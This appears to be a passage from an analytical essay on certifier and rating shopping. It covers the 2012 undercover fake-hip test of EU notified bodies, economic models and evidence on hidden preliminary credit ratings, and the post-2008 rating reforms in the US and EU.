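In 2012 Cohen and undercover reporters from *The Daily Telegraph* tried to get a certificate for a hip implant that did not exist. The *BMJ* published the results as *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012). The implant had a metal ball and a metal socket, which can release cobalt and chromium into the body as they rub together. The journalists modelled it on a hip recalled for safety reasons in 2010. Their dossier disclosed toxic levels of metal ions, so a reviewer could discover the danger by reading it.

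The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company and approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies, in five countries. They went only to bodies that could certify high-risk devices, according to *New scandal over medical devices*, a summary by the public health campaign group EPHA. In *Undercover action*, the journal's editor, Godlee (2012), explained that its ethics committee had approved the plan and that the journalists saw no other way to get the information.

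| Stage | Notified bodies |
|---|---|
| Approached by the reporters | 14 |
| Raised concerns about the implant | 4 |
| Happy to approve it straight away | 3 |
| Received a full application | 1 |
| Accepted the design | 1 |
| Issued a certificate | 0 |

According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a website about implant safety, the reporters sent the full application and a processing fee to a body in Slovakia. Godlee writes that the body that received the dossier was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the implant, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. A visit would have revealed that there was no factory, but a real manufacturer with the same design would have faced little further risk of rejection, since these checks mainly establish whether a factory can make the product as designed. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*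 also mentions a provisional approval in the Czech Republic. This was probably an assurance given in a meeting, since the reporters made only one full application.

Unlike most studies of ratings, the investigation presented the same product to every notified body, so differences in their reactions could not come from differences between devices. The reactions also suggest that a manufacturer would have needed to do little shopping. Three of the 14 bodies were happy to approve the hip straight away. A manufacturer that visited three bodies at random would have had a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and one that visited five would have had a 77 per cent chance.

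These figures assume that the three bodies meant what they said. The 14 were not a random sample of the 78, and the test did not include a safe hip for comparison. It also could not distinguish a body that promised to approve anything from one that had failed to notice the danger.

### Prices and promises

The notified bodies quoted prices from €2,750 to €50,000 to assess the same hip implant. The pollution auditors in Gujarat charged too little to pay for proper measurements, and a notified body that quoted a small fraction of its rivals' price may also have planned to do less work. But the quotes may have covered different services, and nobody established what a proper assessment of the implant would have cost.

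Some representatives openly sided with the manufacturer, including one in the Czech Republic who told the reporters that his organisation was on their side, not the patients'. According to EPHA, some bodies asked for extra money to speed up the process or provide consultancy. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that two bodies in Turkey, which also took part in the EU system, said they would loosen their requirements to get the product through faster. According to Newcastle University, one body's fee depended on whether it passed the application. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a certifier's temptation to lie comes from that kind of fee, but Newcastle's account is brief and second-hand, and gives no amounts.

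The most explicit promises came from agents in Asia. ITC, a Czech notified body, and 3EC, a Slovak one, told the reporters that representatives there could handle applications from outside the EU. The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) describes a meeting with ITC's representatives in Seoul. They quoted $17,000 for certification, four times what the Czech office had suggested, and another $12,000 for consultancy. A notified body may not advise a manufacturer on how to pass the body's own assessment. The agents said a separate company provided the advice, but an employee later admitted the same people worked for both. A manager said none of their clients' applications had been rejected.

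The employee also said that Europe was easier than the United States because manufacturers paid the notified bodies, which therefore wanted applications to succeed. The employee was using the pessimistic view of certification as a selling point. If clients really paid these prices when they could have gone directly to the Czech office for much less, they must have thought the agents' help or the promise of success was worth the extra money.

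A high success rate doesn't prove leniency, though, because careful preparation would raise it even at a strict notified body. A representative of 3EC's partner firm in Hong Kong claimed that 100 per cent of his clients got their certificates, but he also said that he reviewed each file and told the client what was missing before sending it on. His clients may have been improving their applications, unlike a bond issuer who wants a higher grade for the same pool of loans.

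### Replies from the accused

According to Fierce Biotech, a spokesman for SGS, whose Budapest office the reporters had visited, said that the technical review would have found the problems and that the hip would never have received a CE mark. ITC said it had obeyed the law. Its Korean representatives called the Seoul meeting "simply a private talk" and said explanations in such talks could be wrong or exaggerated.

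Sales staff may well promise more than their technical colleagues will deliver. This objection applies to 13 of the 14 bodies, because the reporters never gave them a full application. It is much weaker for the Slovak body, which had read the dossier and accepted the design. So the investigation provides one good example of a failed design review and several of what bodies would say to attract a client.

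Hungary's health authority investigated the notified bodies in its country. It found that they had not issued a certificate, signed a contract or made an offer, because they had too little information about the device. The authority also concluded that the bodies knew about the product's risks and had given the reporters information in accordance with the law. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources published the findings.

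This largely clears the Hungarian bodies of having agreed to certify the hip, but it doesn't establish that they would have refused, because they never assessed a full application. It doesn't fully answer the complaint that an SGS executive had improperly suggested ways to market a Chinese-made implant as European. SGS replied that explaining such labelling is a proper part of understanding a client's needs. The authority was also defending a system in which Hungary was responsible for supervising these bodies.

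Team-NB did not dispute the newspaper's account. It said that the system had proved itself but needed improvements in practice, and that its members accepted strong, uniform supervision. They had also agreed to make their voluntary code of conduct compulsory. The European Commission later said the association had about 30 members, which together issued a majority of EU certificates, though certificates from non-members were just as valid.

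A different defence is that the law itself was lenient, but this does not fully explain the notified bodies' decisions. A manufacturer could rely heavily on published evidence about a similar implant instead of testing its own on patients, and some of the bodies the reporters visited said a literature review might be enough. The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised this practice in a report summarised in UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012). Competition between notified bodies would not be to blame for what they approved if they all had to accept weak evidence, but four raised concerns about the fictitious hip and ten did not, and no rule on clinical evidence required a body to overlook toxic metal levels in the dossier.

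### Inspections and other evidence

The best systematic evidence comes from official inspections. From early 2013, teams of European Commission experts and officials from several countries assessed notified bodies together with the national authority that had designated them. These assessments were voluntary at first, and the Commission's *PIP Action Plan* reports 25 voluntary assessments in 23 countries by November 2014.

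By May 2014 the teams had covered 22 countries and found five to 20 breaches of the requirements at every body they assessed. In about half of the countries, the body had one to six major breaches. The most common problems were poor evidence of staff qualifications, superficial review of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and inadequate checks of sampled technical files for medium-risk devices. The fictitious hip had also tested the review of clinical evidence, so the Slovak body's failure was probably not isolated.

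However, inspectors looked for breaches of procedure and did not measure how often each body approved unsafe devices. A body may review clinical evidence badly because it fears losing the client or because it lacks qualified staff, and the inspections provide more direct evidence of incompetence than of leniency meant to keep clients. They also don't show whether the worst bodies attracted more clients. The teams generally assessed one body per country, and Maxwell called the selection arbitrary, so the results aren't representative of the average certificate.

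The record on unannounced factory inspections is more revealing. The directives had long allowed notified bodies to make them, and an unannounced visit might have exposed PIP's use of the wrong silicone. Of the first 22 bodies assessed, only five had ever made one. Another 14 had provided for such visits in their contracts, terms or certificates but had never made one.

Competition could explain this. A body that made unannounced visits would inconvenience its clients, who could move to one that always gave notice. If all bodies had to make such visits, none would lose business by making them. The practice did begin to spread after the Commission recommended it to every body in September 2013. By April 2014 all 42 bodies at a series of meetings had procedures ready or nearly ready, and most were running trials or real visits. But in 2012 about half of the member states were not asking for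 unannounced visits, which means many bodies may simply have been doing what their authorities expected.

Academic research on the market for notified bodies was at an early stage. Galland (2013), in *The Difficulties of Regulating Markets and Risks in Europe through Notified Bodies*, examined how the Commission and member states struggled to ensure that the bodies were independent and competent. A related study in French, *The difficulty of building an independent European expertise*, points out that the bodies are appointed by states but compete across Europe. It includes a first analysis of how they certified medical devices, and calls for systematic studies of the bodies and of the "black box" of their assessments.

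Such studies might compare, for example, the three German notified bodies that share the name TÜV for historical reasons but compete with one another. A reader responding to the *BMJ* investigation wrote that they had quite different policies on clinical data. If so, manufacturers could find stricter and more lenient bodies even under one national authority. A reader's letter is weak evidence, but the claim is specific enough to check.

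In 2018 a much larger journalistic project, the Implant Files, involved more than 250 journalists from 36 countries. Its European findings mainly concern lobbying against tougher laws. Bowers and Cohen (2018), in *How lobbying blocked European safety checks for dangerous medical implants*, also say that confidential reports of injuries and malfunctions tripled in less than ten years in many European countries. But the number of reports depends on how many devices are in use and how diligently people report problems, as well as on how safe the devices are. Reporting habits certainly varied, since just two member states sent 60 per cent of the incident reports that national authorities exchanged in 2013. The rise therefore can't show that notified bodies had become more lenient, or that lenient ones were gaining clients.

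The evidence on notified bodies is much thinner than the evidence on ratings. Griffin and colleagues could compare two agencies on hundreds of CDOs and see which deals later failed. The evidence on notified bodies consists of 14 conversations, one full application and a few dozen inspections, and there seems to be no study that links implant failures to the bodies that approved the implants. The Commons committee accepted that manufacturers were looking for the least stringent regimes, which it called "forum shopping". It proposed a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to any notified body, so that others could identify the practice. Without such a record, nobody could count how many devices one body had rejected and another had approved.

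### Stricter designation from 2013

In September 2013 the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013*, which made joint assessments compulsory. A member state could no longer designate or redesignate a notified body until experts from the Commission and other member states had helped to assess it. The assessment reports went to all the other states. The regulation also set clearer requirements for staff knowledge and experience, and member states had to monitor each body regularly and withdraw its designation if it did not meet the requirements. One of the first five compulsory assessments led to the rejection of a new applicant.

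Even the voluntary assessments had consequences. By October 2013, according to Maxwell, 12 bodies had undergone one and at least five had lost or suspended designations. The undercover reporters had visited one of the five, the Slovak body EVPU, but it lost its designation for active implants such as pacemakers, not for hips. The European Commission counted only one complete removal from the voluntary assessments, though several other bodies stopped work in 2013 before an assessment or without one.

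When a notified body loses its designation, its clients also suffer because their certificates become invalid. Until another body certifies the product, they can sell only the batches already released. This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid a body that looks likely to lose its designation, which could make leniency less attractive. But they need to know which bodies are at risk, and the public database did not record partial sanctions such as a ban on taking new clients. Authorities also helped affected manufacturers move quickly to another body, which reduced the harm from choosing one that lost its designation.

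Gert Bos, Team-NB's president, said that the extra supervision had greatly improved notified bodies' performance. He had an interest in calling the reform a success, because he worked for the notified body BSI and was arguing that the improvement made it unnecessary to involve the European Medicines Agency in designating bodies for high-risk devices.

The number of notified bodies under the main directive fell from 75 to 58 over several years. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, a journal article about medical software, attributes the fall to the scrutiny that followed the fake hip investigation. The PIP breast implant scandal is a more likely starting point, because the Commission had proposed the joint assessments in February 2012, eight months before the investigation appeared. The number of competitors fell while supervision became stricter, so either change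 could have caused any rise in standards. Manufacturers continued to appoint and pay the certifiers, so a change in that arrangement could not have been the cause.

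## Unpublished preliminary ratings and whether investors can correct for them

Bond investors see the ratings an issuer chose to publish, but usually not the preliminary ratings it collected and decided not to use. Notified bodies similarly kept their refusals confidential.

### From loan pool to published rating

*Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen, 2011) describes how issuers of commercial mortgage securities collected preliminary ratings before the financial crisis. An investment bank assembled a pool of perhaps 50 to 400 mortgages and sent the financial details to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Each agency made its own estimate of the properties' income, tested the loans against a severe downturn and allowed for risks such as too many loans in one region. It then told the bank how much credit enhancement each tranche would need for a given grade. The bank hired two or three of the agencies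 only after hearing from all three. The agencies could still change their requirements, but Cohen's industry sources described a tacit expectation that these would not rise much.

Suppose the three agencies require enhancement of 14, 15 and 17 per cent for a AAA rating. The bank needs two ratings because many investors' rules require two, so it hires the first two agencies and sets the enhancement at 15 per cent, which satisfies both. On a $1 billion pool, this allows $20 million more AAA debt than if the bank had hired the agency that required 17 per cent. Investors see two AAA ratings and never learn that the third agency required more enhancement.

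Requiring two ratings limits the damage. If three agencies make honest, independent errors, a bank that hires the two most lenient and follows the stricter of them gets the middle opinion, which is right on average. But investors may think they are getting the stricter of two agencies picked without regard to their opinions. In the earlier example, where the tranche truly needs 20 per cent protection and the typical error is 2 points, that would give them 21.1 per cent on average. They actually get 20 per cent on average, which is enough but less than they think. An issuer that needs only one rating can use the most lenient of the three.

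An agency whose standards were too strict could lose a lot of work, at an average fee of between $1.25 million and almost $2 million a deal. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) cites a 2007 report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 to 25 per cent after it raised its standards.

However, a missing rating doesn't always mean that an agency was strict. Cohen points out that investors trusted some agencies more than others. A bank that expected to sell the lower tranches to a CDO also had a reason to hire the agencies that would rate the CDO, since those agencies might mark down tranches they hadn't rated themselves.

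### What rational buyers can infer

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) asked whether shopping can still bias ratings when investors fully understand it. Their model has two honest agencies and an issuer that needs a rating to finance a project. The issuer can buy one rating, look at it, and then decide whether to buy the other. It can publish any rating it has bought at no further cost.

In their numerical example, scaled to a project costing $100 million, the project returns $200 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Before any rating, it has a 40 per cent chance of success. Each agency gives a high or a low rating and is right 90 per cent of the time.

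| Ratings obtained | Chance of success | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| One high | 86% | $171m |
| Two high | 98% | $196m |
| One high, one low | 40% | $80m |

If buyers know which agencies the issuer has hired, the issuer cannot gain by hiding a rating, because buyers assume the worst about any rating they don't see. If it hired two agencies and shows only one rating, a high one, buyers will pay only $80 million, so the issuer abandons the project.

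Now suppose buyers cannot tell how many ratings the issuer bought. If they saw one high rating and assumed the issuer had bought only that one, they would pay $171 million. An issuer with one high rating would be tempted to try the second agency. It would have a 79 per cent chance of another high rating, which would raise the price to $196 million. If the second rating were low, the issuer could hide it and still get $171 million. Before the fee, trying the second agency is worth an average of $19.6 million to the issuer, although the second rating improves the decision to invest by only $4.3 million.

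Rational buyers realise that an issuer showing one rating may be hiding another, so they pay less for a project with a single rating. For one set of costs, Sangiorgi and Spatt find an equilibrium (nobody gains by changing their behaviour) in which issuers with a high first rating buy a second 68 per cent of the time. A buyer who sees only one high rating then faces a 31 per cent chance that the issuer is hiding a low one, and pays $143 million for the project. This price is fair on average, but it undervalues projects whose issuers asked only one agency, which are worth $171 million, and overvalues those whose issuers hid a low rating, which are worth $80 million.

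Buyers therefore break even, but issuers go ahead with projects that are worth less than they cost. Of the projects with a single published rating, 29 per cent fail, compared with 14 per cent if buyers knew that the issuer had bought only one. Issuers also buy more ratings than the economy needs. The agencies benefit, because an issuer will pay more for a rating it can hide. When Sangiorgi and Spatt let agencies choose whether to reveal their contacts, openness generally did not last, because an agency could earn more by offering secrecy.

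The model probably exaggerates how well disclosing issuers' contacts with agencies would work. Investors can't safely assume that a missing rating is bad if publishing one costs extra, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, or if the issuer had another reason for not hiring the agency, such as investors' distrust of it.

### One opinion or three

Suppose agencies' estimates typically err by 2 points for the AAA tranche that needs 20 per cent enhancement. Issuers that ask one agency then publish 20 per cent on average, and those that use the most lenient of three publish 18.3 per cent. If half of issuers do each, and investors know this but cannot tell which issuer did which, they do not know how much to correct each published figure.

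The best investors can do is add about 0.85 points to every published figure. This is right on average, but it makes deals whose issuer asked only one agency look 0.85 points riskier than they are, and shopped deals 0.85 points safer. The typical remaining error is 1.96 points. It would be 1.77 if investors knew how many agencies each issuer had asked and corrected each figure separately.

This correction also gives issuers a reason to shop. Investors apply the same discount whether an issuer asks one agency or three, and asking two more agencies lowers the issuer's published figure by 1.7 points on average. On a $100 million pool, that allows $1.7 million more AAA debt. If preliminary ratings are free, every issuer should ask three agencies, and investors should then add the full 1.7 points. The discount would then be right for every issuer, but one that asked only a single agency would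 still face it, because it could not prove that it hadn't asked others.

### What investors charged for the risk

If investors correct for shopping, they should demand higher yields on securities whose issuers are more likely to have hidden a rating. He, Qian and Strahan (2016) tested this on mortgage-backed securities in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* Below AAA, tranches with one rating suffered higher losses than tranches with several. Among tranches with one rating, those with higher initial yields later lost more, but yields did not predict losses on tranches with several ratings. Ratings also explained less for tranches that had only one.

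These results suggest that investors distrusted single ratings and looked for other signs of risk, but they don't show that the extra yield covered the extra losses. For example, if a tranche loses an extra 5 cents per dollar over five years, investors need roughly one percentage point more interest a year to break even. If they demanded only half a point, yields would still predict losses, but investors would have corrected for only half the extra risk.

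Investors could infer much less from the ratings of AAA tranches. Agencies gave two or three AAA ratings to 93 per cent of these tranches, and the ratings agreed 97 per cent of the time. He and colleagues suspect that agencies were catering to investors who could not buy a tranche without several AAA ratings. Buyers can discount a missing rating only if some securities lack one, and nearly every AAA tranche had the full set. AAA tranches also made up most of the debt in a typical deal, so investors had little way to correct for unpublished ratings on most of the debt.

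Investors in CDOs may even have corrected in the wrong direction. In the study by Griffin and colleagues, CDOs with more ratings defaulted more often, yet Sangiorgi and Spatt point out that these CDOs also paid lower yields. Buyers seem to have accepted less interest because the extra rating reassured them.

Investors noticed some warning signs. He, Qian and Strahan found in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2011) that investors demanded higher yields from large issuers, even on AAA tranches. The larger losses on these tranches do not prove that the extra yield was too small, because riskier securities should fall further in a crash even when investors have priced them correctly.

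The evidence that investors correct for bias is stronger for corporate bonds. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated whether each agency tended to rate a given firm more or less favourably than its rivals did. A firm's new bonds were more likely to have ratings from the agencies that favoured it, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed a less favourable rating until after selling the bond. This may be how issuers can still shop even though S&P and Moody's eventually rate nearly every public bond. The pattern was strongest for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts.

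Bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, but investors demanded higher yields on them. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) likewise found higher yields on bonds that an issuer-paid agency had rated more favourably than an investor-paid agency had. Unlike most buyers of structured finance, those investors had a second rating that the issuer could not hide.

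Investors therefore priced in at least part of the bias, though the evidence is stronger for corporate bonds than for mortgage securities and weakest for AAA ratings. The studies show the direction of the correction more clearly than its size. Even if prices fully corrected for the bias, an insurer could still hold less capital against an overrated bond.

### The 2008 New York agreement

Several authorities tried to make hidden preliminary ratings visible. Andrew Cuomo's agreement with the three largest agencies included upfront fees in response to the "free previews" that banks had been getting, according to Mondo Visione's *Attorney General Cuomo Announces Landmark Reform Agreements* (2008). The agreement also committed the agencies to disclose information about every securitisation they received for initial review, so investors could see whether an issuer had approached an agency and not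 used it.

Sangiorgi and Spatt note that the agreement did not stop agencies from charging a second fee, on top of the upfront one, when the issuer published the rating, so an agency could still earn more by being lenient. In their model, upfront fees reduce shopping but end it only if the fees exceed what the issuer expects to gain from another opinion.

The agreement covered only residential mortgage securities, and it came too late to test, because the market had collapsed and the agencies said they were not rating new mortgage securities. The agencies had six months to carry it out, according to Legal Newsline's *Credit rating agencies, Cuomo come to understanding*, and it ran for 42 months. In February 2013, after it had expired, Cuomo's successor began to examine whether the agencies had complied. He sent S&P a subpoena and asked Moody's and Fitch for information. An unnamed official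 said there seemed to have been little effort to monitor compliance, according to CBS News' *N.Y. attorney general eyes credit ratings agencies*.

### The SEC proposal and the EU duty

In 2009 the SEC proposed a wider rule that would have made issuers responsible for disclosure. An issuer that used a rating to sell registered securities would have had to disclose any preliminary rating from a different agency, as well as any final rating it had obtained but not used. The SEC left out preliminary ratings from the agency that gave the final one because it did not want to discourage conversations between companies and their agencies. Investors would therefore not have learned whether a bank had negotiated a better rating from the agency it hired.

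The SEC's proposal tried to close several loopholes. The disclosure duty would have applied even if a salesperson mentioned a rating only in conversation or sent an investor to a website to find it. It would also have applied if the issuer used the rating in a private sale and soon afterwards exchanged those securities for nearly identical registered ones. But an issuer that sold its securities privately and never registered them would not have had to disclose anything. The SEC asked whether agencies and issuers might change how they assigned ratings to avoid the rule.

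The SEC never adopted the proposal. Sangiorgi and Spatt say it lost priority when Congress left it out of the Dodd-Frank Act, whose other requirements for rating agencies kept the SEC busy. The disclosure rules that took effect in June 2015 apply only once an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating. They cover preliminary versions of ratings the agency expects to publish, but not the opinion of an agency that the issuer turned away.

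The European Union's 2009 regulation requires the agencies themselves to disclose the structured products that issuers submit for an initial review or preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then hires them. Investors can therefore see that an issuer approached an agency, but not what the agency thought of the product. Knowing about the approach would be enough for the buyers in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model to correct for the unpublished opinion, but real investors would still have to work out why the issuer had not hired the agency.

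All these rules depend on what counts as a submission or a preliminary rating. An agency can call its view an informal assessment, which is why Sangiorgi and Spatt treat the number of ratings as impossible to verify. An issuer that can predict its rating from an agency's published methods may not need to ask for a preliminary one, and can then avoid a strict agency without creating anything to disclose.

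## Rating reforms after 2008 and the shopping that continued

The rules on preliminary ratings were a small part of the reforms that followed the financial crisis. Other reforms gave more agencies access to the data behind a deal, made agencies easier to sue, made their records public or required a second rating. The United States never adopted a system for assigning agencies to deals, and every reform in the table left issuers largely free to choose which agencies to hire.

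| Reform | Step it targeted | What the issuer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17g-5, from 2010 | Keeping a deal's data from agencies that might object | Hire only the agencies that did not object |
| Dodd-Frank liability, 2010 | Inflating a rating at little legal risk | Hire the agency with the most lenient method |
| Dodd-Frank performance disclosure | Winning work despite a poor record | Hire an agency whose errors have not shown up yet |
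| Removal of ratings from US federal rules | Buying a grade only to satisfy a regulation | Sell to buyers whose own rules still use ratings |
| EU two-rating rule, 2013 | Publishing a single lenient rating | Hire the two most lenient agencies |

### Data for agencies the issuer did not hire

An agency needs details of the loans to rate a mortgage security, and the bank arranging the deal used to decide which agencies got them. Rule 17g-5 ended that control by letting other registered agencies get the same information at the same time as the hired agency. As the SEC describes it, the hired agency must keep a password-protected website listing each structured product it has started to rate, with the type of security, the issuer, the date work began and the address of a second website. On that second website, the arranger makes available whatever it gives the hired agency.

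The SEC wanted to make unsolicited ratings possible, meaning ratings that nobody has hired the agency to produce. Suppose a bank hires an agency that requires 18 per cent credit enhancement and turns away one that requires 22. The second agency can now finish its analysis and publish its 22 per cent figure. Knowing this could happen gives the first agency a reason to resist pressure from the bank.

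But the rule gives the second agency data but no fee, and an unsolicited rating may annoy a bank that could offer it other work. Agencies were already reluctant to criticise each other's ratings. Unsolicited ratings seem to have remained rare, so the rule did little to help investors learn what a rejected agency thought.

The rule may also have stopped banks from getting a better rating by telling one agency less than another. In Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013), Kevin Duignan, then head of structured finance at Fitch, said it had ended "information arbitrage" because all the agencies now knew they were getting the same information. Agencies with the same data should also disagree less, which leaves issuers less to gain from shopping, although the agencies' methods still differ.

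### Liability and disclosure under Dodd-Frank

Making agencies liable for bad ratings reduces their incentive to inflate them. In the earlier example based on the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency could earn $4 million from an inflated rating, and the expected cost to its reputation was $2.7 million. If lawsuits and fines added $10 million to the $15 million it stood to lose if caught, the expected cost would rise to $4.5 million, and the agency would do better by rating honestly.

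Agencies had long argued in court that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Investors who sued therefore had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act, investors could instead show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the security. The act also let the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if it judged the agency's ratings of those securities to be inaccurate.

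A tougher provision, section 939G, made agencies liable as experts for misstatements in the documents that issuers file with the SEC. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) describes how the agencies refused to let issuers include ratings in those documents, and the market for asset-backed securities froze. The SEC then suspended the provision for structured finance, the part of the market where ratings had failed worst.

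Dimitrov and his co-authors tested the effect of the act on corporate bond ratings between 2006 and 2012. If the act led agencies to analyze companies more carefully, ratings should have become more accurate. But the new penalties applied only to ratings that were too high, since hardly anyone sues an agency for being too harsh on a company that survives. An agency could therefore protect itself by lowering ratings in general, without learning anything more about the companies.

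The results fit the second explanation better. After July 2010, the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high as before for otherwise similar bonds. If 40 per cent of bonds had been below investment grade, this would raise the share to about 44 per cent. The odds of a "false warning", a low rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. This increase is only limited evidence of error, because most bonds that deserve a low rating also go a year without defaulting.

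Stronger evidence comes from investors, who reacted less to downgrades after the act. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02 to 0.65 per cent, and the fall in share prices from 2.46 to 1.25 per cent. The financial crisis might have reduced investors' trust in ratings anyway, but a general loss of trust would not explain why bond prices responded to upgrades as strongly as before.

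The changes were largest in industries where Fitch had a small share. The odds of a rating below investment grade in those industries were 2.27 times as high after the act as before it. Dimitrov and colleagues think S&P and Moody's had more future income to protect there. If Becker and Milbourn were right that competition from Fitch had inflated ratings, the act lowered ratings most in the industries where they had been least inflated.

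Lower ratings also hurt companies. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that firms with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the act compared with similar unrated firms. Neither study shows how liability affected structured finance ratings. Dimitrov and his co-authors warn that too much else changed in that market, including the collapse of private mortgage securitisation, to isolate the act's effect.

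Dodd-Frank also required agencies to disclose their methods and the accuracy of their past ratings, and the SEC adopted detailed rules for this in 2014. Mistakes on long-dated bonds can take years to appear in such a record.

Removing ratings from federal regulations did reduce one kind of shopping, without limiting issuers' choice of agency. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a corporate bond was investment grade, its issuer could hire Fitch to break the tie. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that firms near that boundary bought fewer third ratings after Dodd-Frank, and that a third rating made much less difference to the interest they paid. Both changes would be expected if issuers had been buying the grade partly for its regulatory value.

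### Two ratings in the European Union

In 2013 the EU began requiring issuers that wanted a rating for a structured product to hire at least two agencies, and to consider hiring one with no more than 10 per cent of the market. For securitisations made from other securitisations, an agency could generally rate new products from the same originator for no more than four years. This limit restricted the issuer's choice of agency, but only in a narrow part of the market.

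Requiring two ratings works well when there are few agencies but much less well when there are many. In the earlier example, the AAA tranche needs 20 per cent enhancement, and honest agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. An issuer that needs one rating chooses the agency with the lowest requirement, while an issuer that needs two must meet the second lowest.

| Agencies consulted | Average enhancement, one rating needed | Average enhancement, two ratings needed |
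|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 17.2% | 18.3% |

An issuer that needs two ratings and can consult eight agencies gets the same result, on average, as one that needs a single rating and can consult three. The EU encouraged issuers to use small agencies to increase competition, but this may also have given issuers more opinions to choose from.

### Commercial mortgages after the crisis

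By the mid-2010s, seven or eight agencies were competing to rate US commercial mortgage securities. The newcomers appear to have been more lenient. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) found that the newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies, particularly to interest-only tranches, which receive the interest left over after the other tranches are paid.

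The established agencies' ratings rose as newcomers gained market share in a type of product, and were also higher where there was more shopping. Flynn and Ghent call the evidence on market share suggestive. They used measures of share that the established agencies' ratings could not have influenced, which makes it less likely that newcomers grew because those ratings were already generous. Competition seems to have affected standards even after the crisis, when the agencies had very poor reputations and could gain little fee income by inflating ratings.

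S&P's loss of business in one market shows in more detail how an agency tries to win back clients. The market was for rating "fusion" deals, which combine a few large commercial mortgages with many small ones. In December 2010, S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income could cover its debt payments. The new method tended to require less credit enhancement, but S&P's reports to investors still showed figures from the old one. In July 2011, after investors asked questions, S&P withdrew its ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close. The deal collapsed and was not revived for weeks. For more than a year after that, nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal.

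In September 2012, S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion over credit enhancement. Some market participants called the criteria lenient. Within weeks, JP Morgan hired S&P and three other agencies to rate a fusion deal. Some investors saw the use of the other three as an attempt to calm worries about S&P's involvement.

Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, compared S&P's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same tranches. The detailed figures here come from their working version, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (2016). Between 2008 and July 2011, S&P never disagreed with Moody's or Fitch about a tranche of a fusion deal they rated together. When S&P returned, its ratings were on average about a tenth of a notch higher than the other agencies'. Excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA, where S&P could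 not have rated higher, the difference was between a fifth and a quarter of a notch.

The difference appeared in large deals and deals from large issuers, where S&P had the most to gain. S&P did not become more generous on other commercial mortgage securities, where it had kept its clients. It regained only part of its lost market share in fusion deals, and lower prices or better terms may have contributed along with lenient ratings.

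One weakness of the comparison is that it includes S&P's ratings only on deals whose issuers hired S&P. After the scandal, issuers had little reason to hire it unless its rating would help them. If S&P had been lenient on some deals and strict on others, and issuers had hired it only for the lenient ones, its published ratings would look generous even if its average standards had not changed. The new criteria make catering a more natural explanation, but shopping could account for part of the difference.

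The SEC brought charges over both episodes. In January 2015, S&P agreed to pay about $58 million and to stop rating fusion deals for a year. The sum also covered failures in S&P's monitoring of residential mortgage ratings, and S&P paid New York and Massachusetts another $19 million. At pre-crisis fees, S&P would have earned $58 million from rating roughly 30 to 46 commercial mortgage deals. It rated 32 fusion deals between 2008 and 2014, so the penalty was large compared with that business.

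The SEC's case was about what S&P had told investors. US law does not let the SEC object to a lenient method in itself, so S&P could probably have avoided these charges by describing its calculations accurately. When S&P came back in 2016, investors still feared an "arms race" between agencies that would encourage riskier lending, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*. Moody's was arguing that deals backed by a single borrower's loans defaulted so rarely that they could support more debt for the same rating. This argument might have been sound analysis, a bid for business, or both.

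### Choosing an agency for a CLO

The manager of a collateralised loan obligation (CLO) can shop for ratings without asking any agency for a preliminary one. According to ESMA (2023), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, agencies give managers and arrangers tools to simulate the ratings a CLO would receive, so they can identify which agency is likely to rate each tranche most favourably. A rule that requires issuers to disclose their approaches to agencies would miss this kind of shopping, because the manager has only run a simulation.

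CLO managers seem to respond to differences between agencies. GlobalCapital's *The market is the loser in the ratings agency war*, an opinion article, says they came to regard S&P's estimates of what lenders would recover from defaulted loans as unfairly low. They could borrow more against the same loans by using Moody's, which overtook S&P as the leading agency for CLOs. S&P then divided its recovery ratings into finer bands, citing market demand, and GlobalCapital doubted that the timing was a coincidence. In 2020, however, Asset Securitization Report's *Riskier CLOs get big boost from S&P in 'new ratings shopping'* described an academic study in which riskier CLOs could get higher ratings by going to S&P. Which agency is more lenient may therefore depend on the type of loan and the year.

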